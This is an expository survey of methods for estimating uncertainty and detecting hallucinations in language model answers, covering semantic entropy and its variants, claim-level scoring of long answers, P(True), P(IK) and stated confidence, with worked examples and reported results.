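Semantic entropy is computed for a whole question, so every answer to that question has the same score. "Canberra" and "Sydney" share the entropy of 0.82, although their clusters have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35. Swapping those two probabilities would leave the entropy unchanged, even though the model would then usually give a wrong answer. To score a single answer, a user can take the share of samples in its cluster. For the largest cluster, this share is called semantic confidence, and here it is about 0.60. Semantic entropy is also not on a probability scale. With ten samples, it ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to log 10, or 2.30, when they all differ in meaning.

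### Estimating it from a few samples

A program has only the answers it samples, so it has to estimate the cluster probabilities from them. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gives two ways to do this. Suppose ten samples contain "Sydney" four times, "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice and "The capital is Canberra" once.

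The discrete estimator uses only the number of answers in each cluster:

P(c | x) ≈ (answers in cluster c) / (answers sampled)

This gives 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney, and an entropy of 0.67. It needs no token probabilities.

The likelihood-weighted estimator adds up the likelihoods of the sampled strings in each cluster, then rescales the totals to sum to one:

P(Cᵢ | x) = P(cᵢ | x) / Σ P(c | x), over the clusters found

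The totals are 0.60 and 0.35, which become 0.63 and 0.37, and the entropy is 0.66.

Both estimates fall short of 0.82 because none of the ten answers was "Melbourne". An answer with a probability of 0.05 is missing from ten samples about 60% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared estimates from typical sample sizes with those from 100 samples and found the same underestimation. Its corrected estimator accounts for meanings that have not yet appeared, but it can overestimate when a very rare meaning appears early.

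Farquhar and colleagues also length-normalise the likelihoods, so the totals need rescaling to stay below one. Longer wordings still have an advantage after rescaling. With all five Australian answers, Canberra's share rises from 0.60 to 0.77. The discrete estimator avoids this problem, and it did about as well in the *Nature* experiments.

Kuhn and colleagues' original formula averaged −log P(c | x) over the clusters, so a rare meaning counted as much as a common one. For the three Australian meanings, that average is 1.52 instead of 0.82.

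### The *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on all 30 combinations of five tasks and six models. The tasks were trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, questions people had typed into Google, and elementary maths word problems. The models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They answered 400 questions per task, each in one sentence, without the reference passages that accompany some questions.

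For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and had GPT-3.5 judge entailment between them. They drew one more answer at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the reference answer. AUROC then measured how well the entropy of the ten answers predicted an error in the extra one:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
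| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy (over strings, without clustering) | 0.691 |
| Supervised classifier on hidden states | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning gave semantic entropy its 0.10 gain over naive entropy. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The supervised classifier, trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers, did worse when those examples came from a different dataset than the test questions. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage might shrink for stronger models. Later re-tests examine this possibility.

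Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect only confabulations, errors that are arbitrary as well as false. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Resampling exposes this kind of error, but not a misconception that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time.

The test counted errors of every kind, so Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in theory detect other kinds too. This is weak evidence, because the classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset and may have done badly for that reason.

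### When clustering goes wrong

Clustering can fail when one answer is more specific than another, as in an example from the *Nature* paper. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the method put the answers in separate clusters and flagged a confabulation, even though the answers were compatible. One "1998" and two full dates would give an entropy of 0.64 in separate clusters and 0 in a single cluster.

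According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), splitting answers that agree makes the model look too uncertain, while merging answers that disagree makes it look too confident. Overall error rates seem low. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found their clustering 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* cites about 94% accuracy for clustering by a large language model.

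Such averages can hide much higher error rates on particular kinds of answer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29 out of 1. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns texts into vectors to compare their topic and wording, made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other on the key fact.

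Hoche and colleagues therefore trained an encoder to compare answers to the same question. They trained it on answers from Llama 3.1 8B to place correct answers close together and wrong answers far from them. Using the encoder for the clustering step raised the mean AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.577 to 0.840. Training the encoder requires labels showing which answers are correct, so this version is less independent of labelled data than the original.

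The starting figure of 0.610 is far below the 0.790 of the *Nature* study. The models, tasks and answer lengths differ, but the entailment model may explain part of the gap. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its outputs agreed well with human judgements, while Hoche and colleagues used a smaller, specialised entailment model as their baseline.

For very short answers, an entailment model can be worse than plain string matching. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching with a small entailment model on two sets of short-answer questions. This lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100. An audit of 200 merged pairs found 8% clearly wrong.

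Agreement in meaning is even harder to measure for code, because two programs can look alike and do different things. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that entailment models put all the sampled programs into one cluster for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts, so the entropy was zero whether or not the code was correct. The scores did little better than chance. Grouping programs by what they do produced far more varied clusters. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) also groups programs by behaviour, using symbolic execution, a technique that analyses how a program would run on many inputs at once.

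### Degrees of similarity

Even a good entailment model has to classify answers that partly agree as either the same in meaning or different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that hard clusters separate "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house". Their method, KLE, uses a degree of similarity instead.

An entailment model first compares every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The method then turns these scores into a similarity matrix and computes the entropy of its eigenvalues, known as the von Neumann entropy. These last steps are much the same as in KTC, the later method of Dentan and colleagues, which applies them to alternative tokens instead of whole answers.

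For example, two answers with similarity s give the eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. At s = 0 the entropy is 0.69, as for two separate clusters, and at s = 1 it is 0, as for one cluster. If "1998" and "1 October 1998" had a similarity of 0.9, the entropy would be 0.20. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of KLE. When answers are fully similar within each cluster and have no similarity across clusters, the non-zero eigenvalues are the cluster probabilities.

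KLE did better than semantic entropy overall in a test of 60 combinations of models and datasets. With Llama 2 70B Chat, AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions and from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA, but with Falcon 40B Instruct on questions from Google searches, it fell from 0.78 to 0.76.

Some of this gain probably comes from reducing the effect of the entailment model's mistakes. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, KLE scored 0.677 and semantic entropy 0.610 with the standard entailment model. With the better encoder, the scores rose to 0.756 and 0.726, and KLE's lead shrank from 0.067 to 0.030.

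Li and Du (2026) note in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that hard clustering can also depend on the order of the answers. Suppose an entailment model classifies answers A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. If B comes first, all three answers join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, C forms its own cluster and the entropy is 0.64. Li and Du avoid this by letting each answer belong partly to several clusters. They also use Rényi entropy, whose adjustable parameter sets how much rare meanings count.

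A test on more recent models shows that a hard threshold can discard a lot of information. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, grouped answers whose vectors from a general-purpose encoder were similar enough. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong had only one cluster, and so an entropy of zero. Some of these were consistent errors, but others may have been answers with different meanings that were wrongly merged, since Hoche and colleagues measured high similarity between contradictory answers. On the dataset of financial summaries, where the share was 99%, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492 for GPT-5.4, while a von Neumann entropy computed from the same vectors without the threshold reached 0.750. For GPT-4.1-mini, however, the von Neumann entropy reached only 0.468, so removing the threshold does not reliably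 solve the problem.

### Logical relations among answers

Similarity does not distinguish an answer that is less specific than another from one that contradicts it. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction with a score called logical graph uncertainty (LGU). LGU uses one-way entailment and contradiction between answers, both of which semantic entropy ignores.

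The method first forms ordinary meaning clusters, then finds the most specific ones, which no other cluster implies. Each of these receives its own probability plus that of every cluster it implies:

p′(r) = Σ P(c | x), over r itself and all clusters c that r implies

After rescaling these totals to sum to one, the method computes their entropy, called implication graph entropy (IGE). It then multiplies the result by a penalty for conflict:

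LGU(x) = (1 + InS) × IGE(x)

InS, the incompatibility score, is the share of pairs of most specific answers that contradict each other.

For the BSkyB question, "1 October 1998" implies "1998" and receives all the probability, so LGU is 0, which avoids the false alarm. Suppose that on another question a model answers "in the 1920s" with probability 0.5, "1926" with 0.3 and "1929" with 0.2. Both years imply the decade, so its 0.5 is added to each, giving totals of 0.8 and 0.7, or 0.53 and 0.47 after rescaling. The IGE is 0.69. The two years contradict each other, so InS is 1 and LGU is 1.38, compared with a semantic entropy of 1.03.

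This rule can overstate the support for a specific answer. If nine samples were "in the 1920s" and one was "1926", LGU would be 0, although only one of the ten samples gives that year. A low score would then be good evidence that the samples agree on the decade, but not that they agree on the year.

Dong and colleagues tested LGU on four question-answering datasets with eight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its AUROC was up to 7.1 points higher than that of semantic entropy. With Falcon 7B Instruct on Google search questions, AUROC was 0.752 for LGU, 0.732 for KLE and 0.681 for semantic entropy, each with a margin of error of about 0.05. The advantage over KLE is therefore uncertain. The gains over semantic entropy tended to be larger on datasets where more questions produced answers that implied one another, which fits the method's purpose.

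### Predicting the score without sampling

All these methods require several answers to each question, typically five to ten, which multiplies the computation needed. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) avoids most of this extra computation by predicting semantic entropy from a single hidden state.

To train a probe, researchers have the model answer each question once with greedy decoding and store a hidden state. They then sample ten more answers to each question and compute the discrete semantic entropy. They divide the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, using the threshold that keeps the values in each group as close as possible to the group's average. A logistic regression learns to predict the group from the hidden state. Training requires sampling but no labels showing which answers are true. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the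 model.

The probes predicted whether entropy was high with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well with the hidden state from just before the answer began, so a system could decide not to answer before generating any text. Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B background passages that contained the answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy predicted by the probe also fell, although the probe was trained only on questions without passages. This suggests that the probe had learned more than which questions tend to be hard.

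Kossen and colleagues also compared these probes with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. The two kinds detected errors about equally well on the datasets they were trained on. On new datasets, the entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher on average, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that hidden states reflect uncertainty more consistently than correctness because uncertainty is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on outside facts. Sampling ten answers still detected errors on new datasets better than either kind of probe.

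## How are the separate claims in a long answer scored by sampling?

Semantic entropy suits answers that make a single statement. Suppose a model writes two biographies of Marie Curie, one about her birth and education, the other about her marriage and her Nobel Prizes. Neither text implies the other, so two-way entailment puts them in different meaning clusters, even though they don't contradict each other. Regenerating a biography one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the model may write about the person's family in one sample and their profession at the same place in the next. Like the uncertainty that CCP discards, this variation concerns which claim to make, not whether it is true.

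Similarity measures can produce the opposite error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, found that earlier methods gave unexpectedly high similarity scores to all pairs of long answers. Two texts of several hundred words about the same person have so much in common that a wrong date hardly changes the score.

Researchers therefore score the parts of an answer separately. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, describe a pipeline that most of these methods share:

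1. Split the answer into sentences or claims.
2. Score each one by how consistent it is with newly sampled text.
3. Combine the scores, usually by averaging, to get a score for the whole answer.

The methods differ mainly in the second step.

### Checking a claim against whole answers

The simplest approach is to sample the same prompt again and check whether the new answers support each part of the original. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tests five versions of this check on sentences. The first uses an entailment model to estimate whether each sample contradicts the sentence. The second prompts a language model to answer whether each sample supports the sentence, and scores "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The third finds the most similar sentence in each sample. The fourth answers multiple-choice questions using the original and then each sample, and compares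 the results. The fifth fits a simple word-sequence model to the samples and computes how improbable the sentence is under that model.

The SelfCheckGPT paper tested these versions on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely wrong. SelfCheckGPT detected the inaccurate sentences better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did.

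The same check works on single claims. For a claim s and m sampled answers y₁ to yₘ, the score is an average:

c(s) = (1/m) × Σ η(yⱼ, s), over the m samples

Here η measures, from 0 to 1, how well one sample supports the claim. An entailment model gives the probabilities of entailment (pₑ), neutrality (pₙ) and contradiction (p꜀). There are three common ways to turn these into η. The first is pₑ alone. The second, which LUQ uses, is pₑ / (pₑ + p꜀), and SelfCheckGPT's entailment version is one minus this ratio. The third is 1 − p꜀.

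The choice matters most when a sample does not mention the claim. Take the true but minor claim that Gabriel Lippmann supervised Marie Curie's doctorate, and suppose that four of ten sampled biographies mention it:

| Samples | pₑ | pₙ | p꜀ | η = pₑ | η = pₑ / (pₑ + p꜀) | η = 1 − p꜀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that state the claim | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Six that omit it | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
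| Average over all ten | | | | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

If pₑ alone is the score, samples that omit a claim lower its score, so a true claim scores only 0.39 even though no sample disputes it. Zhang and colleagues leave out the neutral class because neutral sentences generally do not affect whether an answer is factual. They also reject 1 − p꜀, because a sample that is irrelevant to the claim does not contradict it and would therefore score high.

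Treating omission as doubt, as pₑ does, still works best on average. Bouchard and colleagues compared the three choices on five models and two datasets, and pₑ ranked claims best in all ten combinations. For GPT-4o's biographies, the AUROC was 0.72 with pₑ, 0.68 with the ratio and 0.63 with 1 − p꜀. This is probably because models seldom invent the same detail twice, so a claim that is missing from most samples is more often false. However, true claims about minor facts also get low scores.

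Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ mainly on whole answers, averaging the sentence scores into one uncertainty score per answer. They correlated this score with FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports. On biographies by three open models, the correlation was between −0.72 and −0.78, compared with −0.51 to −0.59 for semantic entropy applied to the whole text. LUQ's correlation was weakest for GPT-4, at −0.60. GPT-4 declined to answer 13% of the prompts, and its remaining answers were mostly accurate, so there was little variation to predict. Splitting the answers into claims instead of sentences improved the results.

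### Finding the nearest match

Entailment models can struggle when one of the two texts is long. A variant called LUQ-Pair therefore compares each sentence with every sentence in a sample and keeps the best match:

c(s) = (1/m) × Σ max η(s′, s), with the maximum over all sentences s′ in sample yⱼ

The same formula works for claims but requires many comparisons. With 25 claims per answer and ten samples, it takes 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 comparisons, whereas checking the claims against whole samples takes 250. Bouchard and colleagues therefore tested matching on sentences only.

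### Turning claims into questions

A claim can also be tested outside the text it came from. Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to biographies in this way. A language model splits the biography into claims and writes six questions that each claim might answer. The original model then answers each question three times, seeing the text that preceded the claim. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and averages over the questions:

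U(s) = (1/6) × Σ SE(q), over the six questions q

For the claim that Curie was born in Warsaw, a question might be "Where was she born?" If the model answers "Warsaw" twice and "Kraków" once, then three of the four answers agree, counting the original claim, and the entropy is 0.56 nats.

The test for equal meaning is looser than in the original algorithm. Two answers match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" would count as the same. If more than half the answers to a question are refusals such as "unknown", the method assigns the maximum uncertainty.

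Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on FactualBio, a set of GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contain 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) had a slight advantage only after the most doubtful 20% of claims had been removed. The test is small and claims about the same person are not independent, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on other subjects.

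The main source of errors was the questions, which sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each claim requires two calls to write questions and 18 to answer them.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, found that writing a question for each claim also helps adapt other short-answer scores to long answers. Treating the claim as the answer to its own question worked better than treating it as the answer to the original request, such as "Who is George Orwell?" Having the model generate a new answer to the claim's question generally worked better still. Averaging over five questions nearly always worked better than using one.

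### Connecting claims and answers in a graph

*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024) represents the samples and their claims as a graph. A line connects a claim to every answer that entails it. The number of lines at a claim, its degree centrality, is then just a count of the answers that support it. Other measures also use the position of the claim in the graph. Closeness centrality, for example, is higher when a claim is few steps away from everything else:

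closeness(s) = [m + 2(k − 1)] / (sum of distances from s to all other claims and answers)

Here m is the number of answers and k the number of distinct claims. The numerator is the smallest possible sum, since a claim is at least one step from every answer and two from every other claim. Suppose the first of three answers makes claims A, B and C, the second makes A and B, and the third makes A and D:

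| Claim | Share of answers that support it | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 9 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.67 | 13 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.33 | 15 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.33 | 17 | 0.53 |

C and D each appear in one answer, but C scores higher because the answer containing it also contains B, which other answers support. On average, the graph measures improved the area under the precision-recall curve, which also measures ranking, by 6.8% compared with existing methods. Building the graph requires splitting every sample into claims and merging duplicates.

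*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of graph but groups its parts into a hierarchy, and scores a claim by how uncertain it is that a random walk will reach it. On 7,407 claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, about a quarter of them false, its AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for a long-answer version of discrete semantic entropy and 0.61 to 0.65 for SelfCheckGPT. The test did not include closeness centrality, so it does not show that the hierarchy improves on simpler graph measures. SelfCheckGPT's scores are also hard to reconcile with other studies, in which similar checks did much better.

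### Comparing the methods

Bouchard and colleagues tested all four approaches under the same conditions. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick) wrote biographies for 500 FActScore prompts and answered 400 new questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each prompt had one original answer and ten further samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

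The researchers worked at CVS Health, an American healthcare company that maintains uqlm, the open-source software they tested. The software includes every method they compared, so the company has no obvious reason to favour one.

The table shows the average AUROC over the five models, using the best version of each method for each model. The numbers of comparisons and model calls assume 25 claims or five sentences per answer. "Comparisons" are checks of one text against another, and "model calls" are additional requests to a large language model.

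| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Comparisons | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against whole samples | 0.77 | 0.69 | 250 | 11 |
| Claims in a graph | 0.77 | 0.69 | 750 | 31 |
| Claims as questions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 125 | 176 |
| Sentences against whole samples | 0.69 | 0.62 | 50 | 10 |
| Sentences matched to the nearest | 0.64 | 0.62 | 250 | 10 |
| Sentences as questions | 0.67 | 0.59 | 50 | 65 |

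The simple entailment check on claims had the best AUROC in three of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.01 of the best in the other seven. The graph measures need about three times as many comparisons and model calls for almost the same result. Using more than five samples improved the entailment check by less than 0.01, although Zhao and colleagues found that their graph method worked best with nine or ten.

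Claims did better than sentences in most of these comparisons, but the two tasks are not equally hard. In the biographies, 65% to 79% of claims were correct but only 35% to 53% of sentences, because a sentence counts as correct only if everything in it is. The verdicts on sentences were also less reliable. When GPT-4o rejudged a sample, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences. Some of the advantage therefore comes from having more reliable verdicts to predict.

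The scores were more reliable for ranking claims than as probabilities. On biographies, the expected calibration error of the entailment check was between 0.10 and 0.15, and for some graph measures it exceeded 0.6. Ranking is enough to filter out doubtful claims, but it gives no guarantee about the claims that remain. Removing the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%.

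Averaging the claim scores gave a fair estimate of a whole biography's accuracy, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.73 for the entailment check. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, because one doubtful claim is weak evidence about the others.

### Errors in splitting

All claim-level methods depend on how accurately the splitter divides an answer into claims. Two of the CVS Health researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misstated the answer, three claims were missing, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. An entailment model may find support for such a claim, for example "He won it twice", in a sentence about something else. The error rate was low, but the check covered only one splitter, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

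Splitters also produce claims that contain two facts. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, give the example "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan." If every sample gives Osaka but the years differ, the whole claim looks doubtful. Bakman and colleagues found such claims often enough to add a second round of splitting.

When an answer is split into claims that are too small, it is hard to write good questions for them. Bouchard and colleagues discuss the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." If the question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", then "comedian" and "writer" are also correct, and the method counts the variation among correct answers as uncertainty. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one correct answer, but the question reveals it. The original sentence lists five professions, so it allows a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?"

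This helps explain why questions worked better for sentences than for claims in the comparison. It also means the low scores are not a fair test of the method in the *Nature* study, which used coarser claims and six questions per claim, rather than the one that Bouchard and colleagues used.

### Interrogative scoring

Support from other samples is misleading when those samples contain the same false story. Fan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Three described him as an Irish architect, so the claim that he was an architect had 60% support. One of these also included an invented firm, a tower and two awards, since each new sentence has to fit the earlier text. When asked separately for his profession, however, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

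Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ), combines the two kinds of evidence, using up to three questions per claim. The model answers each question several times without seeing the biography, then estimates what percentage of those answers contradicts the claim and the ones before it. The faithfulness of a claim, F, is one minus the average contradiction. For the architect claim, the three answers had contradictions of 0.5, 1 and 1, so F is 0.17. Because one invention leads to others, doubt about a claim carries over to later ones, fading with distance:

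W(cᵢ) = Σ (1 − F(cⱼ)) × e^(−λ(i − j)), over all claims j up to and including i

The constant λ sets how quickly the doubt decreases. The final uncertainty is given as U = S × W, where S is the share of samples that support the claim. As written, this formula would make uncertainty rise with support, so the actual calculation presumably reverses S somehow.

In tests with six models and 50 topics per dataset, IUQ averaged an AUROC of 0.864 on biographies, compared with 0.841 for closeness centrality and 0.833 for the simple entailment check. On LongFact, a set of questions about more varied and generally better-known topics, the figures were 0.740, 0.714 and 0.723, in the same order. The tests excluded refusals.

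Fan and colleagues also checked the answers against later claims instead of earlier ones. If the gain came only from detecting claims invented to fit the preceding text, this should not help. On biographies, it kept about 40% of the improvement over the entailment check, so the explanation accounts for only part of the gain.

IUQ reportedly uses about 47% more tokens than the graph method. That baseline includes tokens spent checking claims against Wikipedia, which is needed only for the experiment. Without those tokens, the increase is about 81%.

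## What happens when a model is asked whether its own claim is true?

IUQ involves questioning a model about the facts behind its claims. P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, is more direct because researchers ask the model whether the claim itself is true.

### One token for any claim

The model first answers a question in the usual way. A second prompt repeats the question, presents the answer as a proposed answer, lists the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops just before the verdict. A program then reads the probabilities of the two options from the model's next-token distribution. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use "Yes" and "No" and rescale the two probabilities to sum to one. With lettered options, this gives

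P(True) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

If "A" has a probability of 0.72 and "B" has 0.08, P(True) is 0.90.

The claim is now part of the prompt, so its own likelihood no longer affects the score. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" do not split probability between them, and a fifty-token claim has no length penalty because the verdict is always one token. Wording still matters because the verdict depends on the prompt, and P(True) becomes less accurate on reworded statements.

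A model can also express the same verdict in different words, such as "True", "Yes" or "That's right". *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper on whether models can have degrees of belief, proposes adding up the probabilities of all the replies that express assent, because any one of them gives too low a figure. Lettered options largely avoid this problem by allowing only one form for each verdict.

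### The original experiments

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, beginning with ordinary multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were difficult for them.

A model can choose among listed options just by comparing them. Kadavath and colleagues made the task harder by replacing the last option with "none of the above", which is right only if all the others are wrong. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it twenty solved examples did not help. It did much better when asked whether a single answer was true or false. Its probabilities were well calibrated on an equal mix of correct answers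 and randomly chosen wrong ones, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

The models had more difficulty judging their own answers. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Including twenty examples in the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. For models of every size, answers written by smaller models were easier to judge. One likely reason is that a sampled answer is already plausible to the model that produced it, whereas a random wrong option may be easy to reject, such as Michael Jackson as the first president of the United States.

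P(True) improved when the prompt also showed other answers the model had sampled. For example, the prompt might list the model's answers to who the third president was (James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington, and Thomas Jefferson twice), followed by the question of whether Monroe is correct. Showing these samples helped more on short answers than on code and maths solutions. It also makes P(True) partly a measure of agreement among the samples, because the prompt shows which answer the model gave most often.

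Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more accurate than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that as models get larger, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them. They ran these tests on base models. The post-trained model they tried on multiple-choice questions was badly calibrated until they raised its temperature to 2.5.

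### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), short for "probability that I know", which is the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. Unlike P(True), which concerns a particular answer, P(IK) is estimated before the model has answered.

To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and used the share of correct answers as the target. If 20 were correct, the target was 20/30, or 0.67. They added an extra output to the model and trained it, together with the rest of the model, to predict this share from the hidden state at the last token of the question.

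The table shows AUROC and Brier scores for two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model. One was trained only on trivia and the other on the first four tasks listed, so the maths word problems were the only listed task not used to train the second.

| Task | Trained on trivia: AUROC / Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
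| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia, P(IK) ranked arithmetic problems very well but was often badly calibrated on new tasks, usually because it was too low. On LAMBADA, it was low for every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would give.

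P(IK) changed with the information in the prompt. The model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%.

A high P(IK) may only mean that a question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. The first model's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on questions that only it answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only the other model answered correctly. For the second model, the corresponding averages were 0.477 and 0.409. The estimates therefore contained only a little information about the particular model.

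Current models can make similar forecasts in words, without extra training. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to resolve each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. They excluded 13 problems. On the remaining 87, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.092 it would have received by forecasting 10.3% for every problem. Research problems are an extreme test, since the model had no record of success on them to learn from.

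### Stating a percentage

The conjecture forecasts are an example of stated confidence, in which a model writes a number such as "80%" in its reply. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) tested stated confidence with GPT-3 on arithmetic, alongside a score based on the probability of the token "True". In one example, GPT-3 gives 897 as the answer to 952 − 55 and adds a confidence of 61%.

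To get P(True), a program reads the probability the model assigns to the verdict "True", whether or not the model writes it. Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its reply, such as "80%". The probability of those tokens measures how likely the model is to write that number, which is different from the 80% confidence it states. Stated confidence works with any chatbot because it doesn't require token probabilities, but it fails if the model doesn't give a usable number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that with one prompt wording, Mistral 7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of its replies on a sentiment test.

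They also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for five open models of three to eight billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question, the models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the probability they assigned to the letter of the chosen option. For Llama 3.2 3B, the expected calibration error was 0.085 with token probabilities and 0.625 with stated confidence. On four easier tests, neither measure was consistently better calibrated.

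Larger models can also state nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that search for evidence before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were correct. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more widely, and it was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

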